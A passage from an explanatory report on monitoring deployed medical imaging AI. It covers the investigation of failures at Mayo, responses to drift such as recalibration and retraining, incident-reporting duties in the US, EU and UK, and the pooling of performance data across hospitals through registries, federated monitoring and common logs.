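Use of the algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy also fell to zero, and the team began investigating in the same way. This time the scanners were still producing series with the right description. The algorithm's clinical sponsor suggested that a recent change to the technical architecture had made the routing impossible, and pointed out that Mayo already used another suitable model elsewhere. The team retired the old algorithm, which freed computing capacity and removed a possible source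 of confusion between two similar models.

The third investigation took much longer. An algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain kept failing, but the specialists who correct its outlines reported the failures in separate tickets, and each case looked unique. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5 percent, so anyone looking only at the average would have seen little wrong.

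At the annual review, the team compared failed runs with successful ones and found that the failures came from large image matrices and thin slices. The first comparison had linked the failures to the new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce such images. The chi-squared value was about 2,800, far above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, but some scans from those machines worked. A scan with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and 0.25 mm slices holds eight times as much data as one of the same body region with 512 × 512 pixels and 0.5 mm slices.

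The team changed the routing rule to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, after checking with users that this would hardly affect their work. This kept the tool available to patients whose photon-counting scans it could process, although excluding all photon-counting scans would have been simpler. Developers also began work on a new model for the newer scanners.

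A fourth investigation traced an odd jump in activity to a new user's mistake. None of the four concerned a loss of diagnostic accuracy. Most of the algorithms outline organs or process images, and people review their output before use. Mayo's experience is therefore good evidence that simple counts reveal routing and technical faults, but much weaker evidence that such a programme would detect an AI that had begun to miss disease. Cook and colleagues also worked on the programme they describe, and they do not report how many alarms were false.

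### Choosing the response

The hospital should choose the narrowest response that removes the risk, and it can combine several.

| Response | When it fits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The signal is weak and no patient appears to be at risk | It needs an end date and a limit that triggers the next step |
| Warn users | Readers can recognise the error and correct it | It does not help if nobody else reads the image in time |
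| Exclude a scanner or protocol | The fault affects only images that a routing rule can identify | Those patients lose the tool, so staff must know |
| Recalibrate | The scores have moved but the ranking is intact, and the manufacturer permits the new setting | It cannot restore a lost ability to rank patients |
| Revert to the old version | The fault began with an update, and the old version still runs safely | The old version's faults return |
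| Suspend | Continued use could do more harm than working without the AI | Staff need a tested fallback |
| Retrain | The ranking has deteriorated and the manufacturer has enough suitable images with reliable answers | The new model can be worse for some patients |
| Retire | A better tool exists, nobody needs this one, or no repair is worthwhile | Staff may still depend on the tool |

*High Time for Pathology AI*, which discusses AI for microscope slides, recommends that departments define warning and stop thresholds in advance. It presents retraining as an option once the cause is known, not as an automatic response to every shift.

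Switching off a tool can slow the work it supports. Without an outline from Mayo's artery algorithm, the specialists' median turnaround was 44 minutes instead of 19. But leaving the tool on could be worse, because it often ran for an hour or more on large scans before failing.

Suppose the specialists wait for every run, and a failed run takes 60 minutes of waiting plus 44 minutes of work. If a share f of runs fails, the average time is 19 × (1 − f) + 104 × f minutes. By this rough calculation, suspending the tool for everyone would save time only if more than about 29 percent of runs failed, because the average would then exceed the 44 minutes needed without the tool. Excluding only the scans that fail would be better at any failure rate.

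Time is the easiest effect to measure, but the same calculation would be misleading for a triage tool. A missed flag can delay treatment, while suspending the tool takes away priority from every urgent patient it would have flagged correctly. If emergency doctors have stopped phoning radiology about suspicious X-rays because they rely on the flags, the hospital has to restore those calls before or when it switches the AI off.

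Retraining is the slowest response and the hardest to check. When developers train a model on new data, it can lose some of what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard on kidney biopsy images. The system adds a new image to the training set only if it resembles the existing training data and the model is confident about it. It then accepts the retrained model only if none of AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity falls by more than 5 percent.

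In five tests, each with one new image, AUC hardly changed, but sensitivity fell every time. The largest fall was from about 62.6 to 59.9 percent. All five updates passed. One image among more than 8,000 is unlikely to have caused these falls, and ordinary variation between training runs is a more plausible cause. If so, any retraining could have a similar effect. The system also rejects unfamiliar images, so it would tend to exclude those from a scanner that had changed a lot.

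New images alone are not enough if the correct answers have changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* explains that experts may have to relabel some of the data if the labelling rule has changed. A change in how a disease appears is harder to correct for, because every method requires strong assumptions about the change.

Hospitals also need a plan for retiring AI software. A study protocol from Oman, *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, is outside imaging but offers a useful model. It calls for written conditions for withdrawal, such as poor calibration or the availability of a better tool, and for steps to remove the software without disrupting care.

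### Aligning the scores automatically

If acquisition shift has moved the scores but left the ranking intact, software can recalibrate them without diagnoses. The method that Roschewitz and colleagues developed gives each score from the changed scanner the value that has the same rank on the reference scanner, with straight lines filling the gaps between observed scores:

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

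Here F_new(s) is the share of examinations on the changed scanner that score s or lower, and F_ref⁻¹ turns that share into a score on the reference scanner. In simulations of continuous use, the researchers refitted the conversion every week from the previous two weeks of examinations. They fitted each scanner separately, so an upgrade to one machine did not alter the scores from another.

After alignment, the average gap between the scores and the actual frequency of cancer on one new mammography scanner fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose sharply on one of three new scanners. It fell by less than 0.01 on the other two, where alignment still restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

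Alignment can do harm when prevalence has changed. Suppose the pneumothorax AI normally flags 135 of 1,000 X-rays. The hospital then moves its most seriously injured patients to one room, where 200 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax. With 90 percent sensitivity, the AI would find 180 of them and miss 20. Alignment would reduce the number of flags to 135, so the AI would miss at least 65.

If prevalence fell to 2 percent, alignment would instead increase the number of false flags. The AI would flag 135 X-rays although only 20 patients had a pneumothorax, so at least 115 flags would be false, compared with 49 without alignment. In both cases, the flag-rate chart would look normal.

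*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) tested this weakness on microscope images of breast cancer. The AI models distinguished dividing cells from lookalikes in images from a scanner that was not used in training. The table gives the F1 scores for one small model, averaged over three scanners. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1. It changes with prevalence, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

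| Share of dividing cells | Old threshold | Aligned scores | Correction from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (35 to 43%) | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.646 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.832 |

Alignment improved results at the natural prevalence and worsened them at the other two. The last column shows an alternative that shifts all the small model's scores by the same amount, chosen to match a larger model's predictions on the same images. It worked better when prevalence changed, but it depends on the larger model being well calibrated. With one of the four larger models, F1 at the natural prevalence rose only from 0.716 to 0.720. The test covered one type of tissue, and Gao and colleagues created the changes in prevalence by removing cells from the sample.

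*Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) found a similar problem with real differences between scanners in knee MRI. Removing the average difference in ranking between scanner models lowered the AUC by 0.038 to 0.049. The scanners had examined different kinds of patients, so much of the difference was useful information about disease.

Before aligning scores, the manufacturer or hospital therefore needs to know whether prevalence has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes how software can check this without diagnoses. The software estimates the new prevalence from the AI's scores, resamples the reference images to match and repeats the comparison. If the difference in image features disappears, a change in prevalence explains the shift. If it persists, the images themselves have changed.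 Prevalence has changed too if the resampling removes the difference in the AI's outputs.

With 500 new images, the method correctly identified an average of 85 percent of prevalence shifts and 89 percent of acquisition shifts. When both shifts occurred together, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85 percent. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in patients' age or sex, so staff still need to check the header fields.

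The prevalence estimate is also a weak point, because a scanner change can distort the scores used to calculate it. On one of Gao and colleagues' scanners, 35 percent of the cells were dividing, but three estimation methods gave figures between 4 and 9 percent. These methods differ from the one used for shift identification, but they also assume that diseased and healthy cases still look as they did before.

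Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. They advise against automatic correction when the cause is unclear. If the new prevalence is known, the software can first resample the reference set to match it.

### Closing the case

The hospital needs its own record of the investigation even if the manufacturer opens a CAPA file. In this invented example, the pneumothorax AI had a baseline flag rate of 14.3 percent in emergency department room 2.

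| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 68 of 250 X-rays flagged (27%) from 3 to 17 March; about 36 expected |
| Checks | Image and result counts normal. Stored baseline images gave the same scores as before. Room 1 unchanged. Patient ages and X-ray views unchanged. |
| Cause and evidence | Detector software changed from 2.0 to 2.1 on 3 March. Twenty X-rays processed with both versions scored higher with 2.1. |
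| Immediate action | AI suspended in room 2 on 17 March. Emergency doctors phone radiology about urgent X-rays. |
| Patients affected | 250 X-rays listed. Reporting times checked for all 25 patients with a pneumothorax; no harmful delay found. |
| Remedy | Threshold of 0.62, which the manufacturer authorised for software 2.1 |
| Test of the remedy | 500 new X-rays in shadow mode: 73 flagged (14.6%), including 45 of 50 pneumothoraces |
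| Decisions | Restart approved by the radiology AI subcommittee. Reporting decision and reasons attached. |
| Follow-up | Review every missed pneumothorax in room 2 for three months |

A test of the repair should use examinations from after the alarm. The flag rate often returns to normal after an unusual week even if nobody does anything, so a normal rate after the repair is weak evidence by itself that the repair worked. A fairer test applies the old and new settings to the same examinations. If the old threshold would have flagged 135 of the 500 new X-rays and the new one flags 73, a change in patients cannot explain the difference.

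The record should also include the AI's results for confirmed cases. Here the AI found 45 of 50 pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 79 to 96 percent). This rules out a severe loss of sensitivity but not a small one, so the radiologists continue to review missed cases.

For a technical fault, the hospital can calculate how many successful runs it needs before concluding that a fix worked. If a share p of runs used to fail and the fix changed nothing, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 20 percent, 14 successes in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. With a failure rate of 5 percent, it takes 59 successes to reach similar confidence.

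The measure must also match what patients need. Mayo's failure rate was bound to fall after it excluded large images, because those images could no longer cause failed runs, but the patients concerned still had no AI outline. A better test would measure the share of all eligible patients who received an outline and how long the specialists took.

If a model is retrained to fix a fault, *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test done before the model was first deployed, because a change that corrects one error can introduce another.

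## Reporting failures and pooling data across hospitals

When an imaging AI harms a patient, or could have, the hospital should report the case externally as well as record it, because the same product may be making the same mistake elsewhere. Medical device law requires manufacturers to report serious events to a regulator, but its requirements for hospitals are much less demanding.

### Who must report, and how fast

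The American rules are in 21 CFR Part 803, the European ones in Articles 87 and 88 of the MDR, and the British ones in the surveillance regulations that took effect in June 2025.

| | What the manufacturer must report | What the hospital must report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur. To the FDA within 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health. | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. A yearly summary to the FDA. |
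| European Union | Serious incidents, to the national authority, within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. | Depends on national law. In Germany, professional users must report suspected serious incidents without delay. |
| Great Britain | Serious incidents, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), within the same 15, 10 and 2 days. | No general duty under device law. The MHRA asks staff to use its voluntary Yellow Card scheme, and NHS organisations in England also record safety events in a national system. |

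The reporting period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the event. Suppose an AI attaches a chest X-ray result to the wrong patient, and a man with a pneumothorax loses his place on the reading list and dies. The hospital and the manufacturer both realise on Monday 1 June 2026 that the software may have contributed. In the US, the hospital has until 15 June to report and the manufacturer until 1 July. In the EU or Great Britain, the manufacturer has until 11 June. Reporting does not require proof that the AI caused the death.

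If the mix-up harmed no one, the American hospital would have no duty to report it. The manufacturer might have to report it, but only if it knew about the mix-up. Emailing the manufacturer is therefore the most useful way for a hospital to report a near miss. The email starts both the complaint process and the manufacturer's reporting deadline.

From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require hospitals to report any serious incident involving a high-risk AI system immediately to its provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

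### Why gradual loss of accuracy rarely fits the form

Incident rules work better for an event with a date, a patient and an injury than for a gradual decline in performance. Suppose a hospital sees 20 pneumothoraces a month and the sensitivity of its AI falls by one percentage point each month, from 90 to 80 percent over ten months. The AI would miss about 31 of the 200 pneumothoraces, compared with 20 if its sensitivity had stayed at 90 percent.

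Nobody can say which 11 of the 31 misses were due to the decline. The manufacturer's instructions list a sensitivity of 90 percent, so any single miss looks like an expected error. A radiologist found each missed pneumothorax later the same day, and no patient died. Even in the tenth month, the AI misses only about 4 of 20, and software still working at 90 percent sensitivity would miss at least that many 13 percent of the time.

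The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) criticizes the FDA's form for offering only malfunction, injury and death as categories. It proposes adding fields for algorithm stability and for differences between the training data and the device's current patients. These fields would help people who search the database later, but not a hospital that has never calculated its AI's sensitivity.

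As written, European law fits the problem better. The MDR's definition of an incident includes deterioration in a device's performance, and Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk. British manufacturers have a similar duty. In the example, 31 or more misses among 200 would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so the increase is significant. But the manufacturer can calculate this only if the hospital reports all 31 misses and all 200 pneumothoraces.

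### What the official databases show

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 that involved devices using machine learning. Sixteen percent described harm and 66 percent a hazard that could have caused it. Ninety-three percent of the events came from a problem with the device, and the largest contributor was the data going into it. Problems with how people used the device made up the other 7 percent but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

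*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports in MAUDE to AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and judged the database inadequate for assessing their safety. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. A product with 50 reports may be worse than one with 5, or it may have more users, or users who are more careful to report problems. The database also contains duplicates, and many reports don't specify whether the AI or some other part of the machine failed.

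Recalls are somewhat easier to count. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6 percent, were the subject of 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

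That last figure is a reason to watch new products closely, but it probably overstates how early recalls happen. Most authorised AI devices are only a few years old, and a device authorised in early 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. The other 890 devices are not necessarily safer. A manufacturer recalls a product after somebody notices a fault, so a company that looks hard for faults may have more recalls than one that does not. In the United States, a "recall" can also be a software patch that leaves the product in use.

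Voluntary reporting can add cases that the law does not cover. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical device problems, now accepts confidential reports of AI errors and near misses, and passes hazards on to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety and compliance leaders, 31 percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35 percent were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output. Respondents encountered note-taking software more often than any other kind of AI, so the percentages are weak evidence about imaging.

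### What pooling adds

A single hospital often has too few patients to measure a moderate decline. If ten hospitals using the same AI each had the gradual fall described above, their combined misses would provide as much evidence after four months as one hospital's would after ten.

Pooling matters even more for rare failures. Suppose the AI fails on 1 X-ray in 20,000, perhaps because of an unusual implant. A hospital that takes 250 X-rays a week has about a 52 percent chance of seeing no such failure in a year, and if it sees only one, it has no others to compare. Together, a hundred such hospitals would see about 65 a year, enough to notice that the same type of implant appears in all of those X-rays.

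Hospitals can also use shared data to tell a local fault from a common one. Suppose ten hospitals use the same version of an AI. Five have detector software 2.1 and the others still have 2.0. At Hospital A, which has 2.1, the flag rate has doubled.

| Where the flag rate has doubled | Most likely cause | Who should investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at hospital A | Its settings, routing or patients | Hospital A |
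| At all five hospitals with version 2.1 and none with 2.0 | The detector software | The AI's manufacturer, with the detector's maker |
| At all ten | A change to the AI, or something that affects patients everywhere, such as an epidemic | The AI's manufacturer |

If five hospitals had doubled rates for reasons unrelated to the detector, the chance that they would be the same five that run version 2.1 is 1 in 252. The comparison is weaker if those five also share something else, such as a region or an archive supplier. The comparison is impossible if the hospitals do not record the detector's software version.

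### Two registries with different purposes

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, which *ACR Comments on AI Action Plan* calls the country's first large-scale quality registry for AI performance in clinical practice. It collects the AI's results, the findings in radiologists' reports and details of the examination, and lets a department compare its figures with those of other participants. Because the registry relies on radiologists' reports, it has the same blind spots as a hospital audit based on them. Agreement between the AI and the reports could also rise at every site at once as radiologists come to rely more on the same AI.

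The Royal College of Radiologists' registry mainly records which AI products British departments use. A department can use it to find others with the same product, but the departments then have to compare results themselves.

Participation in such registries is voluntary, which favours departments that already monitor well. A manufacturer has petitioned the FDA to exempt certain AI that detects, diagnoses or triages findings in medical images from 510(k) review. If the FDA grants the exemption, the American College of Radiology wants continuing participation in third-party registries to be one of the conditions, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. That condition would give manufacturers a strong reason to take part, but the registries would then have to catch faults that FDA review might have caught before any patient was exposed.

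### Monitoring without moving the images

In a federated system, each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summary figures. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) does this for chest X-rays. Luis and colleagues ran two commercial AI products on 898 archived X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. Figures reached a central dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived.

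To find unusual images, the software reduces each X-ray to 27 numbers and calculates Hotelling's T², which measures the image's distance from the average:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of 27 numbers for one X-ray, μ is the average list and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. The average T² in such a set is about 27. The researchers set the limit at 53, and 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust exceeded it. They attribute 90 percent of these to problems such as poor positioning, artefacts and implants.

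The method would have flagged close to a tenth of the X-rays whatever their quality, because the researchers based the limit on the 90th percentile of the same images. The useful result is that most of the flagged images had a visible explanation. However, radiographers cannot correct some causes, such as implants, and nobody tested whether the AI products made more errors on the flagged images.

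The study shows that two trusts can run the same monitoring software without sending patient images out of the hospital. It did not establish whether combining their data finds faults sooner, because the second trust's data on images and AI outputs were lost and the researchers did not introduce a known fault to see whether the system would detect it.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) introduced faults, but only in a simulation. Their AI uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour. They divided its scores among four imaging sites and gave each site an agent, a small program that compares each new batch of scores with a reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They then replaced some scores with random values and measured how well different arrangements of agents detected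 the change.

| Arrangement | Altered batches detected | Unaltered batches correctly passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for all sites together | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Agent per site, shared reference | 90% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Agent per site, reference from that site | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Agent per site, shared reference that adapts to the site | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |

The single monitor missed almost half of the altered batches because normal scores from other sites diluted the abnormal ones, as happens when a department charts all its scanners together. However, using several agents would produce more false alarms. If each of four agents correctly passes 86 percent of normal batches, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm about 44 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the single monitor.

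The agents also produce a joint severity score:

severity = number of sites with an alarm ÷ number of sites monitored

A score of 0.25 from four sites suggests a local problem, while a score of 1 suggests a shared one. This comparison, used in the detector example, requires each site to share only a yes or no.

The ranking of the arrangements is plausible, but the figures are uncertain. Two of the four sites had only 11 and 14 patients in their reference sets, the results varied widely between simulations, and random scores are a crude way to simulate a scanner upgrade. Some of the researchers work for Quibim, a medical imaging company.

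### A common log

Hospitals can pool data only if they record the same things in the same way. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard modelled on the event logs used in computer networks. Every time an AI runs, the system creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, any intermediate results, the output, the outcome, and user feedback.

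The system opens the record when the AI starts, so even a run that crashes is recorded. Staff can add the outcome later, which matters when a missed cancer appears two years after the mammogram. The record stores an identifier for finding the images in the archive, because they are too large to copy into a log.

Four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States produced about 3.1 million records, 93 percent of them from one New York system that predicted whether patients would attend appointments. None of the pilots involved diagnostic imaging. In Bern, the log showed that 16.5 percent of an intensive care AI's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the hospital suppressed them. The log also showed a fault that staff had not noticed, in which the AI predicted lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even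 in patients who deteriorated within eight hours.

These pilots are good examples of what a detailed log can reveal inside one hospital. Each used a different AI, so they did not test whether a global standard would let hospitals compare results, as intended. An imaging department would also need to log the scanner software version and processing settings to explain the effects of an upgrade like the one in Grampian.

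### The FDA's request and the replies

In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with replies due by 1 December. Most respondents supported some form of monitoring, but they disagreed about who should do it and whether it needs new rules.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to set standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It argues that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in software whose workings they cannot see, and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to look for them. Its letter describes AI as continually updating itself, which is not true of most imaging products, but the argument about staff also applies to software that does not change.

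Manufacturers replied that they already have such duties. MedTech Dive reports that the industry group AdvaMed considers the existing quality system rules sufficient and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". The Medical Device Manufacturers Association would reserve special monitoring for special circumstances. The quality regulation does require manufacturers to handle complaints and take corrective action. But those rules depend mostly on somebody noticing a fault and complaining, which is least likely when accuracy declines slowly.

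Professional bodies focused more on work inside hospitals. The American College of Radiology stressed local acceptance testing, governance and continuous monitoring. The American Medical Informatics Association also called for institutions to share data for combined reporting, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

These positions are compatible, since hospitals and manufacturers each hold information that the other lacks. Their dispute is over who should pay for monitoring. Both support "risk-based" monitoring, but agreeing on that general principle does not settle the dispute.

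### The ECRI contract

The FDA has since paid for an attempt at shared monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the work at a conference on 18 November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build a method for measuring the devices' performance over time, and that Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

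In the commentary *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, the physician Yesil (2026) writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. He calls the project a nationwide system, but hospitals that volunteer for an advisory group are likely to be better staffed than average, so it may underestimate how often AI fails in ordinary departments. The project also creates no new duty to report, so a hospital should not wait for the dashboards before contacting a manufacturer.

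### What hospitals can reasonably share

Privacy is the most common objection to pooling, and how serious it is depends on what hospitals share. A full MedLog record identifies the patient and often the doctor, so it should stay in the hospital. Weekly totals carry much less risk, although a count of one at a small hospital could still identify somebody. The hospital can avoid this by combining several weeks.

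Manufacturers are reasonably concerned that, because positive predictive value depends on prevalence, a public league table would make a company with low-prevalence customers look worse than an equally accurate competitor. The results should therefore be published with prevalence and scanner details rather than kept secret. Contracts should let hospitals share performance figures with registries and other users, since a confidentiality clause could stop two neighbouring hospitals from discovering that they have the same fault.

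Liability makes hospitals cautious too, because a record of falling sensitivity could help a patient's lawyer prove that the hospital knew and did nothing. In the United States, a hospital's mandatory device reports are generally not admissible in private civil lawsuits, and federal law also protects the confidentiality of material that hospitals prepare for certified patient safety organisations, such as the one ECRI runs. Neither rule protects a hospital from the consequences of continuing to use a dangerous tool, so a record showing that staff saw the decline and acted is the better defence.

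Cost is the hardest objection to overcome for small hospitals, so sharing should begin with data they already have. Each week, hospitals could share one line of data per scanner, listing the AI version, the scanner software version, and the numbers of eligible examinations, results and flags. This line contains no diagnoses and takes almost no time to produce once the export is automatic. Ten hospitals that exchanged only these lines could distinguish a detector upgrade from a local routing fault within weeks. Measuring sensitivity would still require confirmed cases, and hospitals could start by sharing the number of patients with the disease and the number the AI missed.
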